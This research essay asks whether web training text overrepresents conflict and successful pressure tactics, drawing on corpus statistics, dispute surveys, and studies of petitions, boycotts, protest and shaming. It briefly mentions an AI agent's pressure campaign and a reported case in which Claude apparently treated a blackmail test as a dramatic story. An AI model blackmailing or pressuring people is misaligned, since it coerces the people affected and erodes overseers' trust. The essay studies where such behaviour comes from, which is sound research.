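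Some developers also use blocklists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the makers of C4, a widely used corpus, dropped pages that came from certain websites or contained words from a list of toxic terms. English C4 is weighted heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. Other corpora, such as The Pile (300 billion tokens) and Nemotron-CC (7 trillion), add books, academic papers, code and legal documents to the crawled pages.

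In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) studied how such cleaning affects harmful content. They had a language model label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. They used "toxic" for pages that promote harm and "topical" for pages that discuss it neutrally, such as news reports of violence or a history of riots. The toxic category is much broader than conflict and includes pornography, drug sales and advice on self-harm.

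| Source | Toxic pages of all kinds | Toxic pages: hate and violence | Topical pages: hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Cleaning more than doubled the share of pages that discuss hate or violence without promoting them, and it did not reduce the share that promote them. Mendu and colleagues attribute the increase to quality rules that remove many shopping pages, so news, law and social issues make up more of what remains. Neutral pages about hate and violence outnumber hostile ones by about six to one in the raw crawl and about twelve to one in FineWeb. These ratios are rough because they come from rounded figures, but the increase is clear. Most text about violent conflict in a filtered corpus therefore reports or explains it.

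These page counts don't translate directly into comment counts. If 0.8% of comments were toxic and were spread randomly across pages, a page with 50 comments would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one toxic comment. A filter that rejected every such page would also remove a lot of civil conversation.

Wettig and colleagues provide the most useful figures on forums. They trained a classifier to sort the text of their cleaned crawl into 24 formats, then measured how two popular quality filters changed the mixture. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

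| Format or topic | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Essays, profiles and other long nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
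| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Politics (a topic, found in any format) | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |

Two developers who filter the same crawl differently could end up with very different amounts of argument. The two kinds of forum together make up 5.6% of the text after one filter and 15% after the other, though nobody designed either filter with disputes in mind.

If 7% of the comments in the crawl were toxic, which is typical of the datasets that Avalle and colleagues studied, toxic comments would make up roughly 0.6% of the cleaned crawl and 0.9% of the text left after DCLM-fasttext filtering. This estimate assumes that toxic comments are as long as others and that the filters remove both at the same rate. Both assumptions could be wrong, but only a large error would make open abuse a major part of such a corpus.

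The mixtures behind commercial models are harder to judge. Anthropic named five types of crawled source for Claude Opus 5, none of them forums or newspapers, but it also uses Common Crawl, which contains both.

### Conflict that toxicity scores miss

A corpus with little toxic text can still contain a lot of conflict. Suppose the tenant with the missing deposit writes: "My landlord has kept my money for four months. Here is his name, and here are our emails. If you rent from him, please write to him and share this post." She is publicly shaming him but insults nobody, so a program that looks for rude or disrespectful language is unlikely to flag her post. A cheerful magazine feature about how forty tenants made him pay would probably score even lower for toxicity.

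Deepak Kumar and colleagues read 500 of the toxic Reddit comments they had collected and found that 63% were insults, 12% told someone to leave and 5.5% were threats. None exposed a person's private details (doxxing). The researchers thought their method of finding and sampling comments had probably missed it, and that finer tools might be needed.

Perspective also performs worse on whole web pages than on comments. Mendu and colleagues had experts label 491 pages, and Perspective found only about half of the toxic ones. Part of the shortfall comes from categories such as health misinformation, which Perspective was never meant to detect. But even the researchers' own method found only 61% of the toxic pages about hate and violence. Much of the confusion came from pages that only report one party's hateful statement about another, as news stories about public shamings often do.

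The scores can also rate text as toxic when it contains no conflict. Deepak Kumar and colleagues left out 79 million comments from Reddit's adult communities because Perspective rates the sexual remarks that consenting users exchange there as highly toxic. The toxic share of a corpus could therefore be higher or lower than the share that contains conflict.

The politics row in the table of formats gives a better sense of where polite conflict might be. The topic includes protests, activism, political campaigns and social issues, and it makes up 7.9% of the cleaned crawl, many times the share of pages that promote hate or violence. Many of those pages contain no dispute between particular parties, though, and many accounts of disputes appear elsewhere, such as in family blogs and hotel reviews. If training text heavily overrepresents conflict, the excess is more likely to be in this polite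 material than in abuse. Researchers looking for the source of an agent's pressure campaign would do better to study campaign reports and consumer complaints than flame wars.

### Fiction

Fiction needs separate treatment because its events never happened, so it can't have a reporting bias. Fiction writers also select for conflict more strictly than news editors do, because most plots depend on someone wanting something and someone else standing in the way. If a tenant got her deposit back by writing a second polite letter, the story would end within a page. Writers also decide who wins, so how often confrontation succeeds in fiction depends on genre and what readers find satisfying.

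Fiction makes up a small share of open web text. Wettig and colleagues' category of creative writing, which covers stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, accounts for 1.9% of their cleaned crawl. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu reduces that share to 1.3%, and filtering with DCLM-fasttext raises it to 5.4%, so the choice of filter can change it about fourfold. These figures exclude any whole books that developers add.

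Plots also enter a corpus under other labels. The same classifier groups film transcripts with interviews and podcasts. It puts discussion of films and television under entertainment, which makes up 8.1% of the crawl, and literary criticism under literature, which makes up 4.9%. Reviews and fan forums retell the central confrontation of a popular film many times, in different words each time, so deduplication doesn't remove the repeats. Most people remember the confrontation better than the scenes in which the characters got along, so these summaries may contain an even higher proportion of conflict than the works themselves.

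Fiction may also matter out of proportion to its share of the text, because it supplies motives and private thoughts that news reports and forum threads leave out. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude had mistaken a blackmail test for the opening of a dramatic story, and a model can make that mistake only if it has learned how dramatic stories go. Training experiments, rather than page counts, are needed to find out whether such stories change how an agent behaves.

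### A count that would measure the skew

To measure frequency skew directly, researchers would have to count disputes and record what the people in them did. Many of the tools for this already exist. Mendu and colleagues have shown that a language model can label millions of pages, Wettig and colleagues have released their classifiers, and *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index for searching FineWeb for problematic content.

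1. Choose one kind of dispute in one country and period, such as disagreements over rental deposits.
2. Draw pages about it from the same corpus at each stage: the raw crawl, the cleaned text and the output of a quality filter.
3. For every dispute on those pages, record whether it is real or invented, what the tenant did, how it ended and how many other pages describe it.
4. Ask a random sample of tenants the same questions, whether or not they ever wrote about their dispute.

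The skew towards public shaming is then a ratio of odds:

frequency skew = (shamings in text / other responses in text) ÷ (shamings in survey / other responses in survey)

A result of 1 would mean no skew. In the earlier invented example, 50 disputes involved shaming and 950 were handled quietly. Writers covered 17% of the shamings and 1% of the quiet disputes, which produced 8.5 and 9.5 written disputes. The formula gives 17, which is also the ratio between the two coverage rates.

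If one page in 10,000 described a deposit dispute, a random sample of a million pages would contain only about 100 of them. A labelling program that wrongly flagged just 1% of the other pages would add about 10,000 mistakes to those 100. The researchers would therefore have to narrow the search first, but their search terms could create the skew they wanted to measure. Searching for "scam" or "name and shame" would favour tenants who went public, whereas "deposit" and "landlord" would be more neutral. People would then need to check a sample of the labels by hand, including pages that the program rejected.

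Invented disputes should be counted separately because the survey has nothing to compare them with. Retold disputes need two counts, one of distinct disputes and one of all the pages about them, since a model trains on the pages. The survey must also include a question about whether tenants got their money back, so that their success rate can be compared with the rate in the same set of pages.

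## How most disputes end

Legal-needs surveys come closest to showing how disputes end when nobody writes about them. Interviewers ask a random sample of people whether they have had everyday problems with shops, landlords, employers or neighbours, and what they did about each one. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) counts more than 250 such studies in 110 countries and jurisdictions. These surveys can help show how disputes in web text differ from the disputes people actually have, but not what AI agents learn from that text.

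### Naming, blaming and claiming

Most injuries never become disputes. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes three steps that come before a dispute. *Naming* means recognising that an experience has been harmful. *Blaming* means holding a person or organisation at fault and thinking something could be done about it, which turns the harm into a grievance. *Claiming* means telling that person or organisation and asking for a remedy. A dispute exists once the other side refuses, stalls or offers only part of what the injured person wants.

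Their main example is a shipyard worker who has installed asbestos insulation for ten years and takes his trouble breathing for granted. He names the injury when he comes to see it as a disease, blames when he holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and claims when he asks for compensation.

People drop out at every step, mostly the early ones. They don't notice the harm, blame themselves, or complain to friends but never to the person responsible. Little of this produces any text. A conflict script that opens with a public accusation therefore starts at a point most injuries never reach.

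Publicity can also move people closer to an open dispute. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman in Chicago whom police had strip-searched during a routine traffic stop. After she explained on television how she had won damages, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Similarly, one tenant's quarrel can lead her neighbours to form a tenants' association around it. Written accounts of conflict may therefore increase open conflict as well as record it.

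### What happens to a thousand grievances

*Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) measured the later steps. In January 1980, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen households in each of five American court districts. They asked about 33 kinds of problem from the previous three years, focusing on those that involved at least $1,000 (about $4,000 today) or were similarly serious. They left out business disputes, quarrels within a household, and matters such as divorce that have to go to court. About 42% of households reported at least one grievance.

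Miller and Sarat drew the results as a *dispute pyramid*, with each layer narrower than the one below. The landlord column here comes from multiplying their percentages.

| Per 1,000 grievances | All types | Accidents and injuries | Landlords | Discrimination | After divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 872 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 712 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 105 | 29 | 588 |
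| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 52 | 8 | 451 |

Out of 1,000 grievances of all types, there were about 280 in which people asked for nothing. In another 270, they asked and met no real resistance. In about 220, they met resistance but eventually reached an agreement, and in 230 they never reached one. A record made only of court files would miss 95% of these grievances, and more than 99% of those about discrimination.

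An agent that has been refused is in the same position as the 449 people whose claims became disputes. Nearly half of them still reached an agreement, and more than three-quarters of the disputes involved no lawyer. Tenants did worse than most, and 55% of those who made a claim against a landlord got nothing. The survey didn't record whether people who met resistance asked again politely, threatened the other side or told the neighbours.

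People whose claims met no difficulty were more likely to get everything they asked for (88%) than people who settled after a dispute (about 70%). Miller and Sarat's original figures were 40% and 67%, from which they concluded that full satisfaction often required conflict. But Miller (1983), in *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"*, reported that a programming error had swapped full and partial payment in the accident claims. Among all the people who met resistance, including those who never reached an agreement, only about a third got everything they asked for.

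The correction removes the survey's evidence that conflict leads to better outcomes. It doesn't prove that conflict leads to worse ones, because insurers pay many routine accident claims in full, and people are more likely to resist large or doubtful claims. The original article still contains the mistaken passage, and the correction is a separate document, so a model could easily train on the article without the correction.

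### What newer surveys find

*Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023* (Ames, Gallop and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 10,324 adults in England and Wales about the previous 18 months. Half had experienced at least one legal problem in that time. Because the survey set no minimum value, it includes many small consumer complaints that the American interviewers would have screened out.

Among people with a problem, 8% took no action. For 50%, the most formal step was self-help, which covers talking to the other side, looking up advice and asking friends or family. Another 24% got help from a lawyer, a council, an advice charity or another professional. Another 12% used other formal routes, such as an ombudsman, mediation or a court. Only 5% went to a court or tribunal, and fewer than a third of them said the claim had led to a hearing.

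When the researchers asked, 64% of the problems were over. People described the endings as follows.

| How the problem ended | Share of concluded problems |
|---|---|
| The person put up with it | 22% |
| One side acted alone to sort it out | 20% |
| The two sides agreed, with or without outside help | 19% |
| It sorted itself out | 16% |
| A court, tribunal or other independent party decided | 3% |

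Very few of these endings would make a good story. In the most common, no particular event ends the dispute, and in the next most common, a shop might simply send a replacement. Agreement, the usual happy ending in advice about disputes, accounts for fewer than one in five.

How people respond depends heavily on the type of problem. Among people with consumer problems, 70% went no further than self-help. People in disputes with neighbours were the most likely to do nothing (22%) but also the most likely to bring in a professional (40%). A model that applied a single base rate to all disputes would therefore be wrong about most kinds.

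Surveys elsewhere show similar results, although their definitions differ. In the United States, IAALS's *US Justice Needs*, a survey of more than 10,000 people by a legal research institute, found that 49% of problems had been completely resolved. Its companion article, *US Justice Needs Data Reveals No Americans Unaffected by Justice Crisis*, reports that 14% sought help from a court. That figure covers each person's most serious problem, which probably explains why it is higher than the English one. *Geschilbeslechtingsdelta 2024*, published in March 2026 by WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, found that 61% of respondents had at least one legal problem between 2020 and 2024, most often over something they had bought.

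The World Justice Project, which surveys people in many countries, reports in *The Global Justice Gap* that 17% of people with a problem had given up on it while it persisted, and 39% said it was still going on. Ames and colleagues also found that 17% of problems had ended without being resolved. In about 40% of the countries that Barba and Ponce cover in *Disparities, Vulnerability, and Harnessing Data for People-Centered Justice* (2023), at least half of the people who took a dispute to a third party used an informal or alternative one instead of a court. These third parties may leave no public record of their decisions.

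These surveys give a good idea of how many disputes people handle quietly, outside the record, but they are much less useful for measuring public shaming. Ames and colleagues count social media use as self-help, along with using leaflets and talking to relatives, so a tenant who read a forum about deposits could be counted with one who posted her landlord's name there. The surveys show that court cases are rare and that people abandon many problems, but they can't provide the count of public shamings needed to calculate a frequency skew.

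### Cattle, gossip and threats

A survey category such as "agreement" does not show how people reached the agreement. In the early 1980s, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and other residents of rural Shasta County, in northern California, about cattle that strayed onto neighbours' land. He published the full account in *Order without Law* (1991).

The law in the county required cattle owners to pay for damage by stray animals in "closed range", but usually not in "open range". Economists had used this type of case to argue that neighbours would bargain starting from the legal rule. Ellickson found that residents largely ignored the rule. They believed that a good neighbour controls his own cattle, wherever they are.

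Neighbouring ranchers overlooked minor damage and kept a rough mental account of favours. If one rancher fed another's stray cow for a week, the owner might later help mend a fence. Offering cash could seem unfriendly. Neighbours who expected to deal with each other for decades had little reason to settle each incident separately, as long as the favours stayed roughly even.

When an owner kept letting his cattle stray, his neighbours usually began by telling him about the problem. If that failed, they spread true but unflattering stories about him. Some then threatened to injure or kill the animals, and a few did, although the law didn't permit it. Complaints to officials and demands for money came later, if at all, and lawsuits between neighbours were very rare.

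Cooperation in Shasta County thus rested partly on the possibility of punishment. Gossip resembles public shaming, but its audience is smaller, knows both parties and can often check the story. It works best on people who care what their neighbours think. Online disputes between strangers usually meet none of these conditions, so Ellickson's findings don't imply that exposing a stranger will work equally well.

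His study also suggests that the written record could understate how often mild, local hostility succeeds, which complicates the idea that the record makes hostile tactics look too effective. When gossip persuades a rancher to repair his fence, nobody needs to write anything down, but officials create a file if the gossip fails and the neighbours petition the county.

Ellickson studied one county, which cannot represent all neighbourhoods, and he relied on residents' accounts. Earlier fieldwork found other mixes of responses to disputes. Miller and Sarat cite Merry's study of a poor urban neighbourhood, where people avoided one another, endured the problem, or threatened or used violence. In a middle-class suburb that Baumgartner studied, people seldom confronted relatives and tried to keep family quarrels quiet, but they were more willing to confront people outside the family.

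### A place where unfinished disputes stay visible

Wikipedia stores the history of its articles and the discussions about them, including discussions that reach no resolution. When editors cannot agree, one of them can open a "request for comments" to invite others' views. An uninvolved editor may then close the discussion with a summary of what the group decided.

For *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018), Im, Zhang and colleagues collected all 7,316 requests for comment that they could find from seven years of the English Wikipedia. One of the main problems they found was that many discussions lingered indefinitely even though a formal closure would have helped. The participants' interest and experience affected how likely a discussion was to be formally closed. Many disagreements therefore end without a clear winner, even when volunteers on a shared project have a visible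 procedure for settling them.

The collection avoids one type of success skew because it includes requests that failed to produce a decision. It still misses disagreements on Wikipedia that end without a request for comments, either because editors settle them on an article's discussion page or because one editor lets another's change stand. Researchers would have to start from the edits themselves to study those cases. They could do something similar with code-hosting sites, which usually keep the rejected proposals that NVIDIA left out of its training blend.

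### Why trials are an odd sample of disputes

Court judgments are detailed, public and easy to collect, and some training corpora include many legal documents. But the cases that reach judgment differ systematically from those that settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984).

In their model, each side estimates the claimant's chance of winning. If going to trial costs money and settling costs nothing, the two sides fail to settle only when:

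claimant's estimate − defendant's estimate > combined trial costs ÷ amount at stake

Suppose a tenant is suing for a deposit of £1,000 and a trial would cost each side £200. The right-hand side is then 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40 percentage points. If the tenant has dated photographs of a spotless flat, both sides may put her chances at about 95%. She would accept anything above £750 (her expected £950 minus costs), and the landlord would pay up to £1,150 (£950 plus costs). They settle, so no judge writes about the case, even though the evidence is strong.

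Now suppose the photographs are blurred. The tenant puts her chances at 80% and the landlord puts them at 30%. She wants at least £600, but he'll pay no more than £500, so they go to trial. Large disagreements about the odds are more likely when a case is close, so close cases make up a larger share of trials than of disputes overall.

Priest and Klein showed that if both sides have the same amount at stake and make only small, unbiased errors, claimants win close to half of trials. This holds even if most claims are strong, because the strong ones settle. A new law that favoured tenants might bring them much better settlements while barely changing their success rate in court.

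The prediction fails when one side has more to lose. A landlord with 300 flats may pay off tenants with good cases to avoid a precedent and fight only those he expects to beat, which would push tenants' success rate at trial below half. In *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996), Steven Shavell showed that the rate can take any value if one side has information that the other lacks. The 50% figure is therefore not a reliable general rule, but the argument about selection still holds. A success rate at trial is weak evidence of how claims end overall, or of whether suing was a better tactic than asking again.

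People with more serious problems are also more likely to use a formal process. Ames and colleagues found that 20% of people who rated their problem as very serious used one, compared with 12% of everyone with a problem. A model trained on judgments would learn about disputes from cases that were unusually serious and whose outcomes were unusually hard to predict.

### How far to trust the baseline

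Surveys of disputes depend on memory, and *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a commentary on Miller and Sarat's work, warns that accurate recall is especially difficult for people who avoided a dispute or let it drop. If so, the surveys underestimate the share of grievances that people abandon. Miller and Sarat also asked one person to report for the whole household, a method that the American Bar Foundation now advises against because people know less about others' problems than about their own.

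People also remember being wronged better than doing wrong. In the 1980 survey, 2.8% of households reported serious damage or injury that was someone else's fault, excluding car accidents. Only 0.5% said anyone had accused a household member of causing damage or injury, even though that question set no minimum value. The baseline therefore describes disputes mainly as complainants see them. A landlord might disagree with a tenant's account of who started the dispute and whether it ended fairly.

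Long disputes create the opposite problem, because their endings can be missing from the data. Miller and Sarat followed up only grievances that had ended, which left out people still fighting. In the newer English survey, 31% of problems were still going on or too recent to judge, and for relationship breakdown the figure was 58%. The endings recorded so far may therefore be quieter than those still to come.

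Problems that people call resolved can end very differently. In England and Wales, 48% of them ended at least somewhat in the person's favour, while 24% ended in nobody's favour. A quiet ending can be satisfactory. WODC found that the share of Dutch problems ending in agreement had risen, and that a consistently high share of people considered their agreement fair. But the American Bar Foundation reviews a 1994 American survey in which people who took no action or tried to solve a problem alone were the least satisfied with the outcome.

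Discrimination is the clearest case in which a lack of open conflict may hide injustice. Seven in ten people with such a grievance in the 1980 survey asked for no remedy, though about another quarter complained without requesting anything. Miller and Sarat suggest that some needed a job more than a fight with an employer who had rejected them, and that even winning may brand people as troublemakers. Felstiner and colleagues thought that research on early drop-out might show that too little conflict surfaces. An agent that learned the true frequencies and treated them as advice would tell most people with discrimination grievances to ask for nothing.

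## How often public shaming and pressure campaigns succeed

Surveys of disputes don't count public shaming separately, so they can't show how often it works, such as when a tenant names her landlord online to get a deposit back. Researchers have measured the results of several related tactics, including petitions, boycotts, mass protests and shaming by public authorities. The success rates they report range from 6% to 65%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they defined success. A petition may count as successful if it gets a reply, a boycott if it gets a concession, and an uprising if it removes a president.

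Success rates also depend on whether a study counts every attempt or only those that made the news. The difference between the two rates is the success skew. All of this evidence is about how events become text and doesn't measure what a model learns from that text.

### Petitions

Government petition websites are unusually good sources because they also keep the petitions that failed. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) uses daily signature counts for every active petition to the British prime minister from February 2009 to March 2011. The government had promised an official response to any petition with 500 signatures. Of 8,326 petitions, 534 (about 6%) reached that number. Nearly half of those reached it on the day they opened, and only 31 took longer than a month.

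A reply is a modest result, since the government can reply by saying no. An earlier petition on the same site achieved more. In 2007, 1.8 million people signed it to oppose plans to charge drivers for using the roads, and the government dropped the plans. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014) reports that the petition is widely regarded as influential, and Hale and colleagues add that policy-makers admitted this off the record.

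The site's successor raised the thresholds to 10,000 signatures for a reply and 100,000 for a parliamentary debate. A fast start still mattered. According to *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2013), petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

*What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) covers the parliament of 2015 to 2017, when people submitted 31,173 petitions and the site accepted 10,950. Up to 10,000 signatures, the numbers closely followed a power law with an exponent of 1.42, starting from petitions with ten signatures. The share of those petitions that reach at least x signatures is then roughly:

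share = (x / 10)^−0.42

For 10,000 signatures, this gives a rate of between 5% and 6%, close to the older site's success rate even though the threshold was 20 times as high.

Popular petitions didn't always change policy. The largest petition of that parliament, with 4.15 million signatures, called for a second referendum on leaving the European Union, but no second referendum was held. Two others near the top of the list were incompatible, since one demanded a stop to all immigration (463,501 signatures) and the other asked the government to accept more asylum seekers (450,287).

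The petition pages have little bias toward successful petitions, because failed petitions get pages too. Hale and colleagues knew of no petition that had attracted media coverage before gathering a substantial number of signatures, so news coverage overstates how often petitions reach the signature threshold. It is unknown whether news coverage overstates or understates how often petitions change policy, because some of the most famous ones failed to do so.

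### Boycotts that reached the newspapers

Boycotts aren't listed in a register, so researchers usually find them in the press. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) summarises Brayden King's research on 133 corporate boycotts in the United States between 1990 and 2005, each reported in at least one of five national newspapers. About 25% won a concession. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses.

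*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) applies the figure of a quarter only to "prominent" boycotts, and the success rate for all boycotts could be much lower. The Holmes Report (1992), a public relations trade publication, cited experts who believed that more than 300 organised boycotts of American companies were going on at any given time. This was an informed guess, but it allows a rough calculation. King's sample contained about 33 successes. Assuming every unreported boycott failed, the true success rate would be 11% if the same 300 boycotts ran throughout the study's 16 years, and below 1% if a typical boycott lasted one year, for a total of about 4,800. If unreported boycotts succeeded as often as reported ones, the rate would stay at 25%.

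Results within the press sample suggest that the lower figures are closer to the truth. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. If boycotts that received no attention fit this pattern, they succeed least. Newspaper coverage therefore probably makes boycotts look more successful than they are, by an unknown amount.

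### Boycotts and sales

Whether a company gives in to a campaign and whether it loses customers are separate outcomes, and either can happen without the other. In July 2020 the head of Goya Foods, which sells Latin American groceries, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and supporters responded with a "buycott", urging people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that the boycott attracted more social media posts and news coverage than the buycott, but Goya's sales rose by 22%. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

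Goya's sales rose by 56% in heavily Republican counties, and the researchers found no strong fall in heavily Democratic ones. Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, didn't significantly cut their purchases. Liaukonyte said press stories had led the team to expect sales to fall. Anyone who followed the episode only through those stories would have expected the same.

The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) describes a much larger sample. Danye Wang, Svenja Dube and Hye Seung Lee tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020 to see how both changed after the media reported bad conduct on environmental, social or governance matters. Stores often lost less than one visit a day, and visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks. In many places, first-time customers replaced those who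 stayed away. The sample includes scandals that never led to an organised boycott, so it is better evidence of how shoppers respond to bad publicity than of what campaigners can achieve.

Wang mentions two exceptions. Budweiser retreated from a marketing partnership with a transgender influencer after a conservative boycott. Target's sales fell after it cut back certain merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups, and they have not recovered. Both cases are far better known than the hundreds of firms where little happened, so readers who judge boycotts by the examples that come to mind will overestimate their effect.

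Even heavily publicised boycotts seldom have a visible financial effect. In *From Consumers to Culture Wars*, the social media analysis firm Graphika examined 30 boycotts of American companies between June 2025 and March 2026, picking one prominent campaign a week. It judged that 83% had mainly affected reputations. Only five, or 17%, produced an observable signal such as share-price movement, cancelled subscriptions or a public response from the company. In one, Elon Musk posted at least 26 times in three days urging people to cancel Netflix. Netflix's share price dipped around October 1 and had recovered by October 8.

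Because Graphika chose campaigns for their visibility, the share for all boycott calls is presumably lower. Financial damage is also an imperfect measure of success. Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain also on Graphika's list, brought back its old logo within days of an outcry over a new one, which was what the critics wanted.

### Mass protest

Research on uprisings comes closer to counting every attempt, because a movement large enough to threaten a government is hard to miss. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) analyses 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. A campaign counts as a success if its own efforts achieved that aim within a year of its peak.

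| Result of campaign | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Full success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s, when 65% succeeded. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, say the decline began in 2001. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that since 2010 governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy. The two sets of movements overlap but aren't the same, and the Lab's count extends beyond 2019.

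Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to the movements themselves. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Recent campaigns have also relied heavily on demonstrations and made little use of strikes, which disrupt a government more.

Changes in reporting could account for some of the decline. Chenoweth notes that new technology has made it easier to learn about events that would once have gone unreported, and offers this as one reason for the growing number of campaigns. If older failures were recorded less often than older successes, the early success rates are too high. But this can't plausibly explain the whole decline, because bringing 65% down to 34% would mean that historians missed about 90 unsuccessful campaigns for every 100 they recorded in the 1990s.

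The most widely repeated statistic about protest comes from Chenoweth's earlier research, which found that governments almost always yielded when a campaign brought out 3.5% of the population at its peak. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), an organiser called this "kind of a golden rule" among activists. The rule applies only to campaigns that reach 3.5%, which is nearly three times the recent average. Someone who often reads about the rule but never about the average will expect too much from a typical march.

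Researchers also dispute how much more often nonviolent campaigns succeed than violent ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the book that made the case for nonviolence. They found that the book misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models. They conclude that the data provide no clear basis for claiming that nonviolence has a large advantage, though they don't claim that it backfires.

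Popular writing about protest as a method probably overstates its current success. Whether accounts of individual uprisings skew toward success or failure is unknown. Journalists around the world also covered failed movements, such as those that governments crushed in Syria and Bahrain in 2011.

### What shaming does to targets and onlookers

Studies of public shaming rarely give a success rate. They compare similar cases with and without exposure, which can show that exposure changed people's behaviour but not what share of attempts succeed.

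The clearest results come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator of workplace safety. In 2009 it adopted a standard rule of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications if the fines from an inspection exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. One release from that spring described a Georgia poultry plant fined $73,275 for faults such as missing guardrails, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

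A workplace with fines just above the cutoff is much like one with fines just below it, except that only the first gets a press release. A method called regression discontinuity isolates the effect of the press release by comparing what happens around the two workplaces. OSHA didn't announce the cutoffs, which made it harder for employers to aim for a fine just below one.

The 2017 draft of Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* found that a press release from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) led to 73% fewer violations, and fewer serious accidents, at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. The draft estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, and the published version (Johnson,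 2020) raised that estimate to 210.

This is strong evidence that shaming can work, but under conditions that most people who shame someone online lack. OSHA had inspected the workplaces, so its accusations were credible, and it could impose more fines. Employers improved only in areas where unions were strong, which suggests that they feared what workers might do with the information. The releases also had more effect when local outlets covered them, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

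Other workplaces also improved. Shaming can deter others even when it fails to change its target's behavior. For example, a tenant's post might frighten three nearby landlords into returning deposits while her own landlord ignores it and keeps her money.

Tax authorities use the threat of exposure more directly. For *Shaming Tax Delinquents* (2018), Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano sent letters with randomly varied contents to 34,334 people who owed tax in three American states. Making the debt more visible to others increased payment among people who owed less than $2,500 but had no significant effect on those who owed more. Reminders of financial penalties increased payment for both small and large debts.

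The University of Chicago's *Emails worth $100 million* describes a field experiment in the Dominican Republic. Justin Holz, John List and others tested emails that reminded taxpayers of two possible penalties, public shaming and prison. The emails raised more than $100 million, and large firms responded more than small firms or individuals. That total combines the effects of both penalties, so it doesn't show how much shame contributed.

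When a crowd shames someone, onlookers may start to side with the target. The psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed people racist, sexist or unpatriotic posts along with angry replies, and asked them to judge one of the critics. Participants thought worse of the same critic when many others had joined in, because they felt more sympathy for the offender. The effect appeared across six studies with 3,377 participants. Discover magazine reports an effect of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, which is fairly small, but the crowds in the experiments had only about ten members.

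Sawaoka and Monin asked 3,406 participants across seven studies to judge an offender. A larger crowd of critics made participants feel both more outrage at the offender and more sympathy for them, and the two reactions worked against each other. Recruiting another hundred critics may therefore do little to increase observers' condemnation.

These experiments measured opinions, so they can't show whether a shamed person apologises, pays up or loses a job. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the possibility of public condemnation deters people from making offensive remarks. Johnson's results suggest that fear of exposure can be a strong deterrent. Onlookers in the same episode could both pity the target and take care to avoid being shamed themselves.

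None of these studies establishes how often ordinary people succeed when they shame a landlord, shop or stranger, or how often those successes and failures get written about. Web text could therefore either overstate or understate the success rate of the tactic that matters most to the tenant.

### Which attempts become news

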